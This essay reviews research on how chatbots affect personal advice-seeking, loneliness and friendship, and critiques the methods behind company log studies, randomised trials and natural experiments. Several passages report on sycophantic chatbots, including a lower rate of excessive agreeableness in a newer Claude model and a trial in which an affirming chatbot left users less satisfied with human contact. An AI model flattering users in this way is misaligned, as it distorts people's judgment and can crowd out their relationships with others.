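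The total rises by 0.75 percentage points. The composition change, in which 10 percent of use moves from a rate of 0.5 percent to a rate of 5 percent, would alone raise the total by 0.10 × 4.5 = 0.45 points. The rate within the risky topic also rises by 1 point, which adds 0.30 points because that topic now makes up 30 percent of use. So 60 percent of the increase comes from a change in what people talk about, and the rest comes from the higher rate within the risky topic.

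The split depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the rate rises first, while the topic still makes up 20 percent of use, the higher rate adds only 0.20 points and the change in mix adds 0.55. Neither order is more correct, so researchers should report both or take the average.

The part within a topic can also include a change in composition. "Relationships" covers both gift ideas and whether to leave a husband. If people ask less about gifts and more about leaving, the rate for the topic will rise even if Claude answers each kind of question as before and users accept the answers just as readily. With a finer list of topics, some of the 0.30 points would count as composition. If the question is whether people are taking more serious matters to chatbots, this change in composition is the result to report.

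### What companies report about personal use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of ChatGPT logs, found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in about a year. Work messages more than tripled in that time, but other messages grew eightfold.

More than two thirds of the growth in personal use came from people who already had accounts, so new users with different interests can't explain most of it. It is still unclear whether people change because they get used to ChatGPT or because ChatGPT improves. A user's time since signing up equals today's date minus the sign-up date, so the effects of these three variables are hard to separate, as with age, period and cohort effects. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50 percent more messages a day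 six months after signing up than at the start, but this increase could also have either cause.

In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, so that is more than 47 million daily. With 700 million weekly users at the time, it averages about one per user every two weeks. The share is also compatible with Pew's finding that 10 percent of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, since these people may send many more messages about other things. An article from the United Nations University nevertheless takes the 1.9 percent as evidence against the "myth" that AI is becoming our therapist and companion.

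More recent OpenAI data show the same trend, with the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts falling steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends the series to September 2026 and is one of the few regularly updated records of how people use a chatbot.

Anyone using that series must allow for changes in its composition. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. If older people ask more about work, personal use could appear to decline as they join. Messages involving images and other media have grown to 7.8 percent of the total. Since the shares must add up to 100 percent, this growth reduces the share of messages about relationships even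 if people send as many of them as before.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured advice-seeking more directly. The study took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6 percent of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of those conversations, and relationships made up 12 percent, or 0.7 percent of the 639,000.

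A year earlier, Anthropic had found that 2.9 percent of conversations were "affective", according to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*. The later study's figure, about twice as high, does not show that the habit doubled, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic defined affective conversations by the user's emotional or psychological needs and included companionship and romantic role-play. The later study counted questions about debt and medication, and gave each user equal weight.

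Changes to the AI can also look like changes in people. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable about half as often as the previous version when giving relationship advice. If Sharma and colleagues' ratings were repeated on newer conversations, reality distortion potential might therefore fall even if people relied on Claude as much as before.

According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025), Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot and also found that people increasingly asked for advice about health, careers and relationships. They tended to treat Copilot as someone to talk to on phones and as a work tool on computers. *How people use Copilot for Health* examined more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 and found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions.

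### What the logs leave out

People who don't use chatbots leave no logs, so a company cannot compare its users with anyone else. It also can't follow people to other companies' products. If someone switches from ChatGPT to Claude, they appear to have stopped using chatbots in OpenAI's logs and to have just started in Anthropic's. OpenAI's published Signals data also exclude users who have given an age under 18 or have refused to let the company train on their messages, and both groups may use chatbots differently from other people.

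Logs also record very little of life outside the chat. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22 percent of people mentioned having also sought help elsewhere, such as from friends, relatives or professionals. The others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked instead of Claude, which one would need to know to tell whether Claude is replacing conversations with friends.

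Companies could fill part of this gap by surveying their users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI surveyed people inside ChatGPT and, for heavy users of voice mode, linked their answers to automatic classifications of their conversations. If a company surveyed the same people repeatedly in this way, and asked about friends as well as feelings, it would have a panel with an accurate record of chatbot use.

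Outside researchers can't check the companies' classifications against the original conversations, but they can collect conversations themselves. A separate study also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website for paid online tasks and asked them to donate their entire ChatGPT histories. A program on the participants' own devices removed names and contact details before they uploaded the histories. Academics elsewhere can apply to use part of the collection. Complete histories let researchers follow one person over years, which Sharma and colleagues could not do. But the donors are volunteers, and people with the most private conversations are probably the least willing to share them.

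### AI's favourite words

Researchers can also look for the effects of AI in public writing and speech, without access to any company's logs. Chatbots use certain words, such as "delve", much more often than people used to. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak and colleagues compared how often such words appeared in biomedical abstracts with the frequency projected from earlier years. This projection serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

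Suppose 20 percent of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a list, but 30 percent now do. If nothing else made the words popular, AI must have affected at least 10 percent of abstracts. The true share could be higher, because AI can edit an abstract without using any of the listed words. With real data, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used AI on at least 10 percent of abstracts from 2024.

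*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates the share at 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. The earlier figure is a minimum for abstracts and this one is an estimate for whole papers, so the two do not show a ninefold increase. Still, AI-assisted writing became normal in the field within about three years.

These studies mainly measure text that AI wrote or edited. They can't show that scientists think differently, or even that they read the edited sentences carefully. Some of the excess may also come from scientists who picked up the words from other people's papers and now use them on their own, which can't be distinguished from AI editing using the text alone.

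Speech is better evidence than writing that people are imitating AI, because they rarely use a chatbot while speaking. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks. Words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in the abstracts and were beginning to increase in the talks. But speakers often prepare a talk from the paper or read from a script, and AI may have helped write either.

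In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues analysed more than a million hours of recorded spontaneous speech and found that people used words favoured by ChatGPT more after its release in November 2022. Attributing the increase to ChatGPT assumes that the words would not have become fashionable anyway. If that is right, the study measures human imitation and can detect AI's influence even on people who have never used a chatbot but learned the words from colleagues or podcasts.

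The spread of "delve" is probably the clearest example so far of an eventless shift connected with AI. Nobody could name the day they started saying it, and hardly anyone would think it worth reporting. But it is a shift in vocabulary, and people can adopt a word without adopting the opinions or values of those who used it before them.

### Questions that people no longer post

Question-and-answer websites record something closer to the sisters' case, because they show people asking one another for help. The best-studied is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts there by 16 percent.

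To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They used Russian and Chinese programming forums, because access to ChatGPT was limited in those countries, and mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were worse at mathematics. For example, if posts fell by 20 percent on Stack Overflow and by 5 percent on the other sites, Stack Overflow would be about 16 percent below the level expected without ChatGPT (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84). Some Russian and Chinese programmers probably did get access to ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low.

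A simple count gives a larger figure. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found about 544,000 answers in a period before ChatGPT's release and 425,000 in a period after it, a drop of 22 percent. Because this comparison uses the earlier period as the counterfactual, the 22 percent includes any decline that was already under way before the release.

The drop in Stack Overflow posts measures displaced human help fairly directly, although some questions may have gone unasked because programmers found the answers in other ways. Stack Overflow bans AI-generated content, which limits how much chatbot-written posts could offset the drop. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) treats the decline as a loss of shared knowledge. When a programmer gets an answer in a private chat, the next person with the same problem can't find it.

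*Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's release reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a more general discussion site. It also cites Quinn and Gutt, who found that the questions people still posted on one knowledge-sharing site had become more complex. People may be taking routine questions to chatbots while still asking other people the difficult ones. They may also go to Reddit partly to socialize.

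The same method could be used to study personal advice, by counting how many people ask strangers online about quarrels and break-ups. Even a large fall would be weak evidence about friendship, because someone who would have phoned a friend after arguing with her sister might never have posted about it on a forum. If she asks an AI instead, no public record would show that she has stopped phoning her friend.

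## Experiments that add or remove AI

When the woman who argued with her sister asks a chatbot for advice, nobody can observe whom she would have asked without one. Experimenters address this by randomly assigning who uses AI. In a large enough sample, the groups will contain about the same number of people who live alone or have just been through a breakup, so, as with a split sample, any later difference beyond chance comes from what the experimenters assigned. In panels like Folk and Dunn's, which don't randomly assign AI use, later differences may have other causes.

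In an addition experiment, researchers ask people to use a chatbot more than usual, or give different groups different chatbots. In a removal experiment, they pay regular users to stop for a while. The two designs can produce different results, because someone who has just started using a chatbot has not had time to lose touch with anyone.

### Adding a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with one's company) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did after one week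 and after two, but not after three. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) treats this result as complicating the view that AI companions are inherently addictive.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 78 people in each group at the end, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is several times larger than the effects in the bigger trials below.

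Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided the participants among nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The 981 people who finished became slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

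Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation and a minimum length, but participants decided how much longer to talk. This result is therefore a correlation, and lonelier people may have talked more.

A similar problem affects the comparison of voice and text. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but the expressive voice itself increased use, to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day was therefore about average with the expressive voice but above average in text, so matching people on time spent compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users and undoes part of the randomisation.

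### Warmth, agreement and repetition

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, using a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and returned a month later.

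On a scale from 0 to 100, people at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones better. Signs of attachment grew over the same weeks. Participants in all groups reported increasing sadness that the week's conversations were over, but the increase was faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version also expressed about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the most effusive version put people off.

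Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of the study more than a bond that had been growing all month. Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. They found that 23 percent liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. If everyone's ratings drifted up and down at random, about a quarter of people would land in each of the four groups, so the 23 percent is not alarming in itself. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

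Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out all but very small effects over four weeks. The effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was also not significant. However, people who had talked to a warm version moved about 5 points toward thinking that AI systems really are conscious. A single session left no such difference a month later.

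In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot (one that affirmed whatever the user thought), a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

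Both results are comparisons with a neutral chatbot, so they show the effect of agreement rather than of AI itself. They also don't show how far anyone's preference moved, because the survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the one each person had been using. The difference between the groups appeared early and lasted, with no sign that it kept growing.

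Another of their experiments suggests how an agreeable chatbot could take a friend's place. Each of the 592 participants described a problem, named the person they would normally ask about it, and then had one conversation about it with either the sycophantic chatbot or the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had talked about the problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand it. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might value her friend as much as ever but see no reason to call.

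Some effects seem to come from repeated use alone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version used what people had said in earlier conversations, another used their answers to a questionnaire, and the third used neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more useful, told it more and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not significantly affect how close people felt to the chatbot or whether they regretted what they had shared. By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people in general to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots.

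Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. This is likely, but without a group that used no AI, they can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of answering the same questions day after day. They also report that people in two of the groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But their analysis compares comfort with people to comfort with the chatbot, and that gap would also widen if participants had only become more comfortable with the chatbot.

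### Fourteen days without AI

Experiments that add AI need people who do not already use it much, and such people are becoming scarce. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away instead, as other researchers had done with Facebook. Between May and July 2026, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

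The control group gave up AI for a day to make it harder for participants to guess which group was which. People who know they are in the treatment group may report what they think the researchers hope to hear. Zhao and colleagues also hoped the one-day task would reduce dropout in the control group.

These participants mostly did not use ChatGPT for company. Eighty-four percent used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection.

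Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. In-person contact rose by 0.18 and the sense of having social support by 0.10. In short daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported more interactions with people, and the difference widened over time. Time spent socialising was higher by 0.13. This difference was not significant on average, but it also widened over time. There was no significant effect on mood, general well-being or hours of work.

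Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey, and the difference in loneliness was 0.16. This does not show that the benefit had grown, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. Judging by the published p-values, they run from about 0.01 to 0.19 for the earlier difference and from 0.03 to 0.30 for the later one. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

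An effect of 0.10 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3. When a significant effect is much smaller than the one a study was planned to detect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because a lower one would probably not have been significant. The result needs repeating with a larger sample.

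### Practical help and small contacts

Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT displaces contact with other people even when nobody uses it for company. A man who asks his mother for a recipe also gets a few minutes of conversation, which he would miss if he asked ChatGPT. In written comments, some participants described going back to asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues during the two weeks.

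Only 7.7 percent of the comments mentioned turning to people for something the writer would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9.2 percent credited extra free time or fewer distractions from devices, which giving up a video game might also have provided. About 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives. If lost contacts were the main cause, we might expect the heaviest daily users to benefit most from stopping, but they did not. People who had held accounts longer did benefit more. This fits a habit that slowly crowds out others, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to displacement.

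The evidence for displacement is therefore suggestive, but Zhao and colleagues changed people's AI use and then saw their contact with others change. That makes their evidence stronger than the panel data from which Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for AI companionship.

If the explanation is right, practical help from AI could produce an eventless shift that is very hard to notice. The man with the recipe does not feel he has lost anything, and his mother does not know that he would otherwise have called her. A survey limited to AI companionship, advice-seeking and delegated judgment would miss him, because he isn't seeking companionship and a recipe is hardly personal enough to count as either of the others. A company studying its logs would file his message under cooking or practical guidance, where nobody would think to look for a change in family life.

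### Who takes part and who finishes

All these trials relied on paid volunteers, and some lost many of them.

| Trial | Length | Main comparison | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Replika or word games | 183 | 85% |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Nine kinds of ChatGPT use | 2,539 | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot | 2,028 | 90% |
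| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 1,364 | 84% with AI, 90% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Personalised or ordinary chatbot | 1,107 | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | Fourteen days or one day without AI | 625 | 80% |

Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or wrote too little, so their findings come from unusually diligent people. In the removal experiment, 14 percent of the 14-day group and 26 percent of the control group did not complete the final survey. Money may explain the difference, since the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the control group less than $6.

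Uneven dropout could produce a false result here, as in a panel. About 12 more people in every 100 left the control group. Their departure alone could produce a gap of 0.10 only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. A difference that large is unlikely, though a smaller one could account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they corrected for dropout.

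The sample also leaves out the people most attached to AI, who would not give it up for $40 a week. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group used AI at least once when they were not supposed to, which probably makes the estimate a little too low.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, even when researchers can hide which version it is. Someone who has gone two weeks without ChatGPT may report feeling less lonely because she expects to, or because she thinks the researchers expect it. Participants did not also report being happier, which is mildly reassuring because someone eager to please probably would have. But loneliness and contact with others were both self-reported.

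### From one person to a society

Ibrahim and colleagues write that small effects on individuals can add up to meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. As a rough illustration, if we call the loneliest fifth of 100 million people lonely, and loneliness follows a bell curve, lowering everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations would reduce the share above the old threshold from 20 to 17.3 percent, a difference of 2.7 million people.

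But the experiments measured what happens when one person changes her habits while nearly everyone around her keeps theirs. The multiplication assumes what statisticians call *no interference*, meaning that what one person does doesn't affect another person's results. That assumption fails for friendship, because a conversation involves two people.

Suppose two friends each start five conversations a week with the other, ten in all, and using AI leads a person to start only four. If one friend uses AI, they have nine conversations, and an experiment would record a loss of one. It would not measure the other friend's loss of the same conversation, because she is not in the sample. If both use AI, they have eight conversations, so the loss is twice as large.

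The error can also go the other way. An office worker who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks may find her colleagues happy to help, partly because everyone else is still asking ChatGPT instead of them. If the whole office gave it up, the most knowledgeable person would get many more questions and might become less friendly to the people asking.

Over a longer period, friends and institutions adapt. Someone whose friends no longer ask for advice might suggest a walk instead, and the friendships would continue. An employer might close a help desk that few people use, and then those who preferred to ask a person could no longer do so. Once most people ask a chatbot first, phoning a friend about a minor problem could begin to seem like an imposition, even to someone who never uses AI. A few hundred volunteers scattered across a country cannot change a social norm in this way, so experiments on them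 do not measure the effects of such a change.

We also can't tell from a few weeks what happens over years. If a habit made people lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations every two weeks, after a year the average person would be lonelier than 99 percent of people are now. If each two-week increase were half the one before, the total would never exceed 0.20. In both cases, the increase after the first two weeks would be 0.10. In the trials, some effects faded (the appeal of a warm chatbot), some grew (sadness at the end of the week) and some stayed level (the preference for a sycophantic adviser). In the 1990s, Robert Kraut, one of Zhao's co-authors, found that new internet users became less socially involved, but when he and his colleagues followed up some of the same people a few years later, the harm had largely disappeared.

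Researchers could also misread removal experiments on people who grew up with AI. The participants in the removal experiment had lived most of their lives without chatbots, so when they lost ChatGPT they could go back to asking colleagues and relatives. Someone who has asked chatbots her questions since she was eight has no earlier habit to return to. Two weeks without them might make her lonelier, and researchers could then conclude that AI protects her from loneliness, when growing up with it may be the reason she has so few people to ask.

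### What to ask next

Experiments are most useful for establishing mechanisms, which surveys can then look for in whole populations. To follow up the removal experiment, a survey could ask respondents how many people they asked for practical help in the past week. If displacement matters for a society, that number should fall over the years, and fall most among people who use AI for practical tasks. If it stays level, the effect is probably too weak to matter or something else is making up for it. To follow up the work on sycophancy, a survey could ask people who discussed a problem with a chatbot whether they still wanted to talk to anyone about it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to like a warm chatbot less but became sadder to leave it, so surveys should ask separately whether people enjoy a chatbot and whether they would miss it.

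Researchers could also assign whole offices or student residences to go without AI, so that the people a participant would normally ask also go without it. This would capture some of the interference between people, but it requires a larger sample. With individual assignment, a simple comparison needs about 3,100 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. Colleagues tend to resemble one another, so with groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 6,100 people in some 300 offices. Bans on AI in schools cover far more people who know one another, but nobody chose those schools at random.

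## Natural experiments and the question of cause

Suppose a well-run survey finds that 60 percent of adults asked a friend for personal advice in a typical month of 2019, but only 52 percent did in 2026. Chatbots spread during those years, but so did working from home, and the pandemic broke habits that some people never resumed. Smartphones had already been taking up people's evenings for a decade. The decline may also have begun well before 2022, which older survey series could show.

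Experiments can separate these causes, as when Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, but they usually change the habits of scattered individuals for a few weeks. A *natural experiment* can cover a whole college or country. It is an event outside the researchers' control, such as a ban or a gradual launch, that leaves some people with a technology and others without it, for reasons largely unrelated to the behaviour under study.

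### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to analyse such an event is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers take the change where the technology arrived and subtract the change where it did not:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot launches in region A but not in region B. The share of people who asked a friend for advice in the past month falls from 60 to 54 percent in A and from 56 to 53 percent in B. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, −6 − (−3), or −3 percentage points. A's higher starting share doesn't affect this estimate, and neither does the pandemic, provided that it lowered both shares equally.

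That condition, called the *parallel trends* assumption, is that A would have changed by as much as B without the chatbot. If remote work was growing faster in A and would have lowered its figure by 5 points anyway, the chatbot accounts for only 1. Nobody can observe how A would otherwise have changed, so researchers check whether the two regions followed similar trends in earlier years, though this can't rule out something else happening in A just as the chatbot arrived.

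Spillovers also distort the estimate. People in B have friends in A, and some of those friends now call less often. If this caused 1 of the 3 points that B lost, both regions would have lost only 2 points without the chatbot, and its effect in A is −4 points.

Research on AI faces a greater difficulty because few places still resemble B. Researchers can compare places with more and less AI use, but they see only part of the effect. If chatbots lower advice from friends by 1 point for every 10 percent of people who use them, a region with 60 percent users loses 6 points and a region with 40 percent loses 4, so the comparison shows a difference of only 2 points. Estimating the full 6-point loss from that difference requires assuming that the effect is proportional to use. The comparison would also miss anything that reached both regions equally, such as a new feeling that one shouldn't bother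 friends with small problems.

Some researchers compare topics or words instead of people. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) reports a fall in online questions about the programming language Python relative to questions about another language, R. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, the research on speech discussed earlier, compares each of ChatGPT's favourite words with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release. This *synthetic control* fails if ChatGPT has changed the use of the other words too. To reduce that risk, the researchers left out near-synonyms and words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely.

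### Facebook comes to college

Facebook offers the closest precedent. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public only in September 2006. In between, it admitted one group of colleges after another, and users had to have an email address from a college on the list. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. Their basic equation was

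poor mental health = college + survey wave + β × Facebook + student characteristics + error.

The college term accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and the wave term accounts for whatever affected all students in the same semester. With both included, β is the difference-in-differences estimate. It was 0.085 standard deviations, which means mental health got slightly worse. The paper equates this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25 percent, and to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job.

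Facebook came first to selective colleges, whose students already reported worse mental health. That difference in starting level does not bias the estimate, though a difference in trend would. The earlier and later colleges showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived, and allowing each group its own linear trend reduced the estimate only to 0.077. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students in the same college and survey wave who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they had enrolled in different years. Those with longer exposure reported worse mental health.

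The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including the roughly 15 percent without an account. This is an advantage for research on social change, because the estimate includes the effects students had on one another by joining, most of which experiments on individuals miss.

The comparison did not last long, because nearly all American colleges had access by the end of 2005. The simplest method then compares colleges just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If the harm grows with time, it is also growing at the comparison colleges, and the estimate comes out too low. Methods that avoid this problem could follow the effect for only two semesters. Facebook was also a different product then. It had no feed of content and no general photo sharing, as a post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), points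 out.

### Robots and religion

In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) studied a slower change that is much more loosely linked to its supposed cause. They argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help, and need it less once machines seem able to do almost anything. Four of their five main studies are observational.

Across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent a decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare. Across 110 American metropolitan areas, religion also declined faster where the number of robots grew faster. These comparisons resemble difference-in-differences because they compare changes between places, but robots did not arrive for reasons unrelated to religion. Countries with many robots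 are mostly rich and may have reached the point in the sequence described by Stolz and colleagues where religion was about to lose importance anyway.

Jackson and colleagues adjusted for national income and checked whether mobile phones or access to electricity also predicted religious decline. Neither did, and they take this as a sign that automation is special. The check is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone in rich countries had electricity long before 2006, so differences in access could hardly explain why some of those countries changed faster than others.

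Their third study followed people in New Zealand for 11 years and used the importance of programming in a person's job as a stand-in for exposure to AI. People in jobs where programming mattered more were less likely to believe in God. Among those who answered at least six times, the odds ratio was 0.93 for differences between people and 0.98 for changes within one person, where 1 would mean no link. The second figure is more relevant, and even that weak link could reflect new colleagues or a move to a big city. In the fourth study, 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer reported their contact with AI one week and their religiosity the next. Those who reported more contact were less religious, after adjusting for earlier religiosity, but the study had no second factory for comparison.

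Only the fifth study used random assignment. It had 1,371 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences and say whether the reading strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Agreement was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale among those who read about AI. This supports only a narrow causal claim, because a believer may well feel closer to God after reading about photosynthesis and no different after reading about ChatGPT, without losing any faith. The other four studies make automation a plausible cause of the decline of religion, but they don't justify the word "explains" in the paper's title.

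### The same trend, read in two ways

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to figures cited by Braghieri and colleagues. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame the rise largely on smartphones and social media. Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who study the same subject, think the evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

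Twenge and Haidt point to the rise in adolescent depression that began in the early 2010s, as smartphones became common among teenagers, and was steepest among girls, who use social media more than boys do. Similar rises in several other countries count against a purely American explanation. Odgers replies that much else changed in those years, including families' finances after the 2008 crisis, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may turn to social media more. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski calculated that digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt objected that this average mixes television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link is considerably stronger for girls on social media.

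More correlations of this kind would not settle the dispute, because the two sides are partly arguing about different comparisons. Haidt has a point that if a whole class moves its social life online, a girl without a phone may be as lonely as the others, so comparing users with non-users would show almost nothing. But the same argument could explain away any weak correlation, so it needs support from comparisons between whole communities.

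The Facebook study supports Twenge and Haidt's claim that social media can do harm, but it gives less support to their view of how much. Braghieri and colleagues extrapolate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, assuming its effect stayed constant and did not accumulate. That is a large share for one website, but it leaves about three quarters of the rise to later platforms or to causes unrelated to social media. Odgers and her colleagues are right that we can't distinguish between these explanations from the trend alone.

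Research on AI could end up in the same position. If friendship declines during the 2020s, some researchers will point to the timing and others to small differences between users and non-users, and both observations may be correct.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block came suddenly, so users had no time to prepare, and it lasted four weeks. Economists have studied the block mainly through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because the site records what each programmer does in public projects, to the second.

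*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France after Italy banned ChatGPT. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Their total activity showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no significant overall effect on output in the days after the ban.

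*Beyond Code* covers 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and estimates that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Estimates of the same ban's effect therefore include a halving, no clear change and a modest loss, depending on the outcome, the comparison countries and the number of weeks. Researchers who study the next ban should settle these choices in advance.

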